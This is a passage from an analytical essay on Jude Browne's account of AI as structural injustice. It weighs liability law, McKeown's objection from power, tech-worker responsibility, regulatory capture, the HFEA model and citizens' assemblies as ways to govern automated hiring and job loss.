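Britain took a lighter approach in a 2023 white paper, in which the government asked existing regulators to apply five broad principles, such as fairness and transparency, without a new AI law. Browne argues that this "pro-innovation" approach fails to address the structural injustices inherent in the growing use of AI. Her criticism is plausible because the equality regulator can investigate a biased hiring tool, and the data regulator can investigate how an employer handled applications, but neither can decide how much of recruitment employers should automate. The white paper did plan for central government to monitor risks across sectors, but monitoring a trend such as the automation of recruitment does not give anyone the power to change it.

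The Labour government that took office in 2024 promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but it had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 let organisations fully automate significant decisions in more situations, provided that people can contest the result and obtain human review. The Act illustrates what worries Browne, because it preserves individuals' remedies against particular decisions while making it easier for organisations to shift decisions from people to machines.

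### How far liability can stretch

Liability law can adapt to some of the difficulties AI creates. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Manufacturers are strictly liable for defects, so an injured person does not have to prove carelessness. The directive also addresses much of the problem of opacity. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the damage, the claimant need only show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

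The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination, so it would help the family of someone killed by a self-driving car more than it would help Mobley. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have filled part of this gap by making it easier to prove fault in claims about AI. The Commission used biased recruitment as an example when it presented the proposal in 2022. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. European job applicants can still use ordinary discrimination law, under which an employer must disprove discrimination once an applicant has shown facts that suggest it.

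Market-share liability goes further because it does not require a claimant to identify who harmed her. The leading case is the Supreme Court of California's 1980 decision in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*. Many companies had made DES, a drug that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Some daughters of women who took it developed cancer decades later and could not find out which company had made their mothers' pills. The court allowed them to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each company would pay in proportion to its share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills.

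Tort law compensates people for wrongful harm. In *Sindell*, the California court required only a link between a group of companies and a group of victims. The case is a counterexample to the claim, which Browne attributes to Young in Browne and McKeown, that all forms of tort law require a link to a particular agent.

But market-share liability would be difficult to extend to most harms from AI. DES pills were practically identical, so market share was a reasonable measure of how much danger each company had created. Hiring tools differ in their data, labels and customers, and a vendor with a large market share may have the least biased product. There was also no doubt that DES had injured the women. If every hiring tool worked well and employers still excluded people with long commutes, a court could calculate each vendor's market share and still find nothing to hold the vendors liable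 for.

But liability is only one part of law. A government could tax automation to pay for retraining, or build homes near jobs, without blaming anyone. Mantouvalou and Wolff (2024), in *Structural Injustice and the Law*, argue that legal reform can reduce or even eliminate some forms of structural injustice. Browne would not disagree, since she objects to law and politics that depend on finding fault.

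### The objection from power

Maeve McKeown thinks that Young, and by implication Browne, is too lenient on powerful people. In her chapter in Browne and McKeown, she divides structural injustice into three types. It is pure when nobody intended it, could have foreseen it or can remedy it, though she doubts that any real cases are pure. It is avoidable when powerful agents could foresee and remedy it but fail to do so. It is deliberate when such agents keep it going because they benefit from it.

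She disputes Young's main example, housing deprivation, which she classes as avoidable because landlords could charge less and governments could change the law. She cites research by the sociologist Matthew Desmond, who describes a legal aid programme that ran in the South Bronx from 2005 to 2008 and prevented eviction in 86 per cent of its cases. Sweatshops are her example of deliberate injustice, because large clothing companies lobby and set lax standards to keep labour cheap. In her view, agents who fail to use their power, or use it to prolong an injustice, bear moral responsibility.

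McKeown's test can be applied to AI companies, although her examples do not include them. A vendor can compare how its software scores older and younger applicants. If it finds an unjustified gap and leaves it alone, the resulting harm is avoidable. If it also lobbies against compulsory audits because they would reduce its profits, the harm starts to look deliberate. The result is different for the decline of human work, because a single company lacks the capacity to solve the problem. If it refused to automate, it might lose its customers to competitors. A government has more capacity, and it can hardly call mass unemployment unforeseeable when technology companies publicly predict it.

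Part of the disagreement between Browne and McKeown is about words. Browne would probably call the vendor's neglect of a known bias fault-based, because people can trace it to the vendor and most would condemn it. McKeown calls it structural but still blames the vendor. But a government that does nothing as jobs disappear may break no law or accepted norm, so its inaction can count as legitimate on Browne's definition. McKeown's view is more convincing here, since it would be strange for a government to escape blame just because most governments behave the same way. However, her argument depends on someone having the capacity to act, and it gets harder to say who does as a harm spreads across companies and countries.

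### Sharing responsibility for biased AI

Other writers have applied Young to AI without making untraceability so central. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, use health care as their case study and treat AI bias as a structural injustice. Browne's stricter definition would exclude bias traceable to a negligent developer. Lin and Chen argue that developers cannot achieve fairness by computation alone, because the imbalance of power in making and using AI would remain. They want everyone who takes part in the unjust structure to help reform it, and they make practical recommendations for people in different social positions.

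In *AI and Structural Injustice*, Himmelreich and Lim propose structural injustice as a general approach to AI governance. They separate its analytical part, which uses social science to explain how structures produce outcomes, from its evaluative part, a theory of justice. This separation is useful because tracing the causes of a disparity does not show that it is unjust. It also exposes the lack of a theory of justice that Reiman found in Young. Kasirzadeh, whose approach is closer to that of engineers, wants to correct the practice of algorithmic fairness and calls the result "responsible algorithmic fairness".

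Buddeberg, in *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI*, draws on both Young and the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel. Buddeberg argues that people share responsibility for examining both AI systems and the norms by which they judge those systems. This would help with a difficulty in Browne's theory, which takes the legal and moral norms of the time as the measure of legitimate action. A company that rejects applicants because they live far away may be following accepted business practice, but people can still discuss whether they ought to accept that practice.

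## Who should act: civil society, technology companies or a public body

Discussion alone does not change a norm, because someone has to organise people to act differently. Young gave this task mainly to citizens. She doubted that officials would use the state's powers against structural injustice, since governments tend to serve the private interests of companies and other powerful groups. Campaigners outside government can act on their own and put pressure on the state.

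One movement of this kind is United Students Against Sweatshops, which American students founded in the late 1990s. Universities license their names and logos to clothing companies, and the students pressed their universities to deal only with companies that disclosed where their factories were. They could do this without proving that making a particular sweatshirt had injured a particular worker.

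Browne agrees that private interests often take hold of states but denies that this is inevitable. She admires social movements, but thinks they have little chance of changing the structural effects of AI unless a state coordinates what millions of people do. In an interview she recounts, the futurist Amy Webb advised people to pay attention, speak up and make many small changes through their daily decisions. The interviewer, Wajahat Ali, replied that he was exhausted and that nobody would care what an average person said. Browne thinks Webb is right, but finds the advice seemingly impossible to follow because nobody has the job of choosing and coordinating the changes.

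Her point about coordination applies well to automation. An employer that keeps human recruiters bears the cost alone, whereas a law would bind its competitors too. But citizens sometimes coordinate without a law. In 2023 Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for 148 days and won a contract under which studios cannot require them to use AI. They did not have to show that a studio had wronged anyone. However, they already had a union and a small number of employers to bargain with. People rejected by hiring software usually do not know one another, and many do not know that software rejected them.

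Young also allowed for using the state. Her main difference from Browne is that she relied on people outside the state to put pressure on it, while Browne wants to give members of the public a place inside it.

### What technology workers can do

In 2020 and 2021, before her book appeared, Browne worked with Drage and McInerney to interview AI practitioners and other staff at one multinational technology company. Their paper, *Tech workers' perspectives on ethical issues in AI development* (2024), reports which ethical issues these workers considered most pressing. The researchers used feminist theory to interpret the answers, and Christina Gaw funded the work.

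They found that the word "bias" caused confusion. Statisticians use it for a systematic error in an estimate, while most other people use it for prejudice, so two engineers who agree to remove bias from a hiring tool may be planning different things. Workers also did not necessarily see a connection between the company's diversity policies and the products they were building. Their most concrete worry was "legacy systems", older software that was hard to monitor and maintain and hindered building more ethical products.

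In a companion paper based on the same interviews, the three researchers identified obstacles to taking responsibility. Businesses and AI products kept changing, so responsibilities assigned at the start of a project soon went out of date. Engineers had little incentive to do routine maintenance, although the products depended on it. Workers also faced personal and organisational barriers to treating a product and its effects as their own.

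All three obstacles could affect the hiring software that rejected Sandy. The engineer who chose its training data might have moved to another team by the time an employer used it. Her successor might not be promoted for checking old software against new applicants, and he might assume that the software's effects were the employer's problem.

The researchers recommended that companies stop treating responsibility as a fixed assignment and help workers keep responding to a product's effects, which they call "response-ability". They also wanted companies to value care and maintenance more, and to build a shared culture of responsibility instead of leaving it to individuals. The last recommendation resembles Young's view that people must change structures together, but the abstracts of the two papers do not mention her. The cases also differ in an important way, because a company can order its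 staff to maintain a product and can be liable if they do not, whereas nobody can give such orders to everyone in a housing market.

In *Infrastructural justice for responsible software engineering*, Robinson, Buckley and colleagues (2024) apply Young's social connection model to software. They spread responsibility among everyone involved in its development, including users and people it affects who do not use it. They criticise engineers for often thinking that their responsibility ends with the assigned task. In one example, an engineer wrote a program that moved an X-ray device up and down above a table. A technician later set the device to table-top height while a patient was lying on the table, and it crushed the patient. The program met its specification, but nobody had specified a safeguard.

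The example supports their criticism of narrow tasks better than it supports spreading responsibility so widely. Investigators could identify who wrote the specification and who failed to test it with a patient in mind. Young's model is more useful for their main case, deepfake software, which volunteers develop in open-source communities and anyone can copy and change.

Interviews at one company can show that a problem exists and how workers explain it, but not how common it is elsewhere. These interviews also took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, after which many businesses began building products on models that another company had trained. This probably makes it harder for workers to feel responsible for a product's effects. In *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, Widder and Nafus (2023) describe a similar difficulty, which they found before ChatGPT's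 release when they interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and academia. Engineers who assembled systems from existing modules often did not think the questions in ethical guidelines were theirs to answer.

More recent research suggests that the obstacles persist. In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster (2025) reviewed the literature and found four common barriers: the belief that technology is neutral, workers' lack of power to act, the division of systems into modules, and organisational culture. Technical remedies, such as software for detecting bias in data, do not address most of these barriers. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports in-depth interviews with engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. The engineers readily identified risks such as unfair automated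 decisions, but many lacked the authority, incentives and support to act on them.

These findings make it hard to blame structural harms on engineers' ignorance. A company would prevent some traceable harms by giving its engineers time and authority. But managers who reward maintenance will still want to sell the product. No change in one vendor's culture would lead it to ask whether employers should automate less of their recruitment, and even if it did ask, another vendor could supply those employers.

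### How regulators lose their independence

Browne's own answer depends on showing that a state can resist the industries it regulates, a problem she had examined before she wrote about AI. *The Regulatory Gift* (Browne 2020) starts from the theory of regulatory capture, in which an industry repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

Companies can capture a regulator without bribing it. Mervyn King, governor of the Bank of England during the 2008 financial crisis, said that banks had overwhelmed their regulators with money, time and legal effort rather than buying them off. Regulators may come to depend on the industry's experts because they cannot follow the technical details ("information capture"), or absorb the industry's outlook by working and socialising with its staff ("cultural capture"). Information capture is an obvious danger with AI, because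 the companies hold most of the data about their systems and employ many of the people who understand them.

Browne also describes a process she calls regulatory gifting, in which a government openly weakens regulators to benefit industry, whether or not industry asked for it, and presents this as good for the public. Her main example is Britain's Public Bodies Act 2011, which let ministers abolish or merge public bodies without long parliamentary debates like those that had created many of them. By 2015 the government had abolished 290 bodies and merged another 165 into fewer than 70. Further legislation required the surviving regulators to consider the desirability of economic growth, and ministers set a target of saving businesses three pounds for every pound that new regulation cost them.

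Browne accepts that some of these cuts may have served the public, but she objects that regulators who must keep proving their usefulness to business become easier to capture. The pressure has continued under Labour. In January 2025, ministers who wanted regulators to do more for growth replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority with a former head of Amazon's British business.

Regulatory gifting makes Young's doubts about the state harder to answer. Careful appointments might protect a regulator's board from an industry, but not from a government that can replace the chair or abolish the regulator.

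### The fertility regulator

Browne finds elements of a better model in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which has licensed British fertility clinics and embryo research since the early 1990s. It grew out of a 1984 report by a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Warnock wanted scientists and doctors on the board, but also substantial lay representation and a lay chair, so that the public could trust it not to serve "sectional interests".

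Browne's best evidence for the model is the HFEA's work on mitochondrial donation, which newspapers described as creating "three-parent babies". In this treatment, doctors move the nuclear DNA from an egg or embryo with unhealthy mitochondria into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria, so that the child does not inherit a serious disease. The HFEA consulted experts, religious groups, patients and other members of the public before recommending that licensed clinics be allowed to offer the treatment. Parliament legalised it in 2015. Browne also uses the HFEA's record to answer the objection that regulation stifles innovation. In 2016 the HFEA licensed the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit genes in embryos for research, when China was the only other country that permitted such work.

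However, lay members of the HFEA are not a cross-section of the public. Ministers appoint them, and "lay" means only that they do not come from medicine or embryo research. A former bishop of Oxford has served as the HFEA's interim chair. People like him may be independent of clinics without knowing much about the lives of tenants or shop workers.

The HFEA's finances are another weakness. In 2015/16 it got 79 per cent of its income from fees paid by the clinics and laboratories it regulated. It had 66 staff and a deficit of about £885,000, so it needed more money from clinics but also had to show that it was not a burden on them. A former communications director, writing for the Progress Educational Trust, a British fertility and genetics charity, recalls that it was already "a shambles" in 2002. Its budget had not increased since the HFEA was created, although it had many more clinics to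 inspect.

The government also planned to abolish the HFEA after 2010 and dropped the plan only after strong opposition in Parliament. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics objected to the later duty to consider growth, calling it either unnecessary or "pernicious" and arguing that a justified restriction should not be weakened because it costs money.

Even a well-funded HFEA would be an incomplete model for dealing with structural injustice. Browne distinguishes minimal regulation, which stops unsafe practice and false advertising, from more substantive regulation, which anticipates what a technology will do to society. In the case of egg freezing, the HFEA can check that a clinic stores eggs safely and tells women the truth about their chances. But some large technology companies pay for employees to freeze their eggs, and if enough employers did so, women might feel expected to postpone having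 children, even though no clinic had broken its licence.

### A permanent place for the public

In *Putting the Public into the Public Body*, the fourth chapter of her book, Browne (2025) proposes to address such effects through "lay-centric governance". She would reshape public bodies on a large scale and change how much weight they give private and public interests. Members of the public would be central to their decisions, not just consulted. Browne acknowledges that no such system exists yet. Britain's public bodies already employ about 300,000 people and have budgets of over £220 billion, so her proposal would redirect a large part of the existing state.

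Her proposal draws partly on mini-publics, small assemblies of citizens who study a question, discuss it and make recommendations. Organisers usually choose the members by lot, with adjustments so that they resemble the population in age, sex and other respects. Browne discusses the Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016, whose first subject was the country's constitutional ban on abortion. Its 99 citizen members, chaired by a Supreme Court judge, met over five weekends and heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides, while the public could watch online. In April 2017, 64 per cent of those voting supported allowing abortion without restriction as to reason. A parliamentary committee considered the recommendations, and in May 2018 about 66 per cent of voters chose to repeal the ban.

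The Irish assembly considered a definite question that, under the constitution, had to be settled by referendum. Few questions about AI are so definite or can be settled by a single vote. A mini-public could recommend limits on automated recruitment, but it would disband before anyone knew whether employers were obeying the limits or whether the limits had helped. A standing body could demand data, compare results over several years and revise its decisions. It could also have legal powers, whereas the Irish assembly could only advise.

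Members who serve on a permanent body for years may become insiders like the experts they were meant to balance. Replacing them regularly would help, but would give more influence to the permanent staff. Paris has tried a compromise, a permanent assembly of 100 residents whom the city selects by lot and replaces at intervals. Claudia Chwalisz examines it in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (2025), a series of seven essays on citizens' assemblies and AI. In 2024 the city council adopted measures on homelessness that assembly members had drafted. This is encouraging for Browne, since homelessness is Young's example of structural injustice, but the elected council still had to approve them.

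### Who sets the agenda?

Whoever chooses a lay body's questions can limit what it achieves. In 2023 Meta worked with Stanford University on a forum in which about 1,500 people from four countries discussed how AI chatbots should give advice and interact with users. Participants could improve Meta's policies, but the company had not invited them to decide whether it should build chatbots. The Irish assembly had a less self-interested sponsor, but parliament still chose its subjects.

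A body that worked this way would probably neglect structural injustice, which arises from practices that most people take for granted. Browne's account of substantive regulation implies a wider role, since a regulator would look ahead for effects on society and advise the government about them. The German-speaking part of Belgium shows how lay people might do this. It has a permanent citizens' council that chooses subjects and convenes separate assemblies to study them.

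People outside a lay body also need a way to object when it gets something wrong. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that AI can serve the public's interests only if the public can contest decisions collectively. A randomly selected panel might include nobody who had lost a job to automation, and its members might think cheaper services were worth the lost jobs.

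### Could companies capture lay members?

Lay members have no career in the industry to protect, which makes some forms of capture less likely. But they would know less about AI than the regulators whom companies already overwhelm, so they would be more exposed to information capture. Browne answers in *The Regulatory Gift* that a public body should combine expert knowledge with the public's concerns, and that it needs enough money and independence from politicians and profit. These conditions are sensible, but the article does not explain how lay members should choose between experts who disagree.

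The Irish assembly managed this partly because doctors and lawyers could explain abortion without relying on a company's secrets. A body for AI would need the legal power to inspect systems and data, and its own experts who did not depend on the industry for work. Lay members could judge whether long commutes should count against job applicants without understanding every detail of a neural network, if someone they trusted had established that the software was penalizing long commutes.

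### Pace and foreign companies

AI would require a faster process than mitochondrial donation did. The HFEA began reviewing the evidence on mitochondrial donation in 2011, four years before Parliament changed the law, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. Belgium's government convened 60 randomly selected people to discuss AI over three weekends in early 2024, but European negotiators had already agreed on the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could advise on later policy but not influence the law's central decisions.

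In March 2024 about 450 Taiwanese citizens met online to discuss deceptive content, including scam advertisements that used faked videos of celebrities. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that made large platforms responsible for verifying advertisers. Other pressures also contributed to the law, and fraud is an easier target than structural injustice because it has culprits. Still, the case shows that public deliberation need not take years. DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* argues that local assemblies can test ideas and adapt quickly. It mentions more than 150 documented examples of local AI governance, though these include official impact assessments as well as public deliberation.

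Browne's structural questions may also change more slowly than AI products. It was reasonable to ask how much of recruitment employers should automate before ChatGPT existed, and it will still be reasonable when today's models are obsolete. A lay body could set limits on such practices and leave technical staff to decide how those limits apply to each new system.

A public body would find it harder to enforce its limits against companies abroad, a problem that *The Regulatory Gift* does not address. The HFEA licenses clinics in Britain, but British patients can travel elsewhere for treatment that it forbids. A British body could regulate employers in Britain that use hiring software, even if the vendor was in California. It could also make foreign vendors meet conditions before selling to British customers. Taiwan has used such power over its own market, fining Meta in 2025 for breaking its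 advertising rules. But neither method would help a British worker whose employer lost its customers to an automated competitor overseas. To help such workers, Browne's public bodies would need agreements with other countries, or a government willing to support people who lost their jobs.
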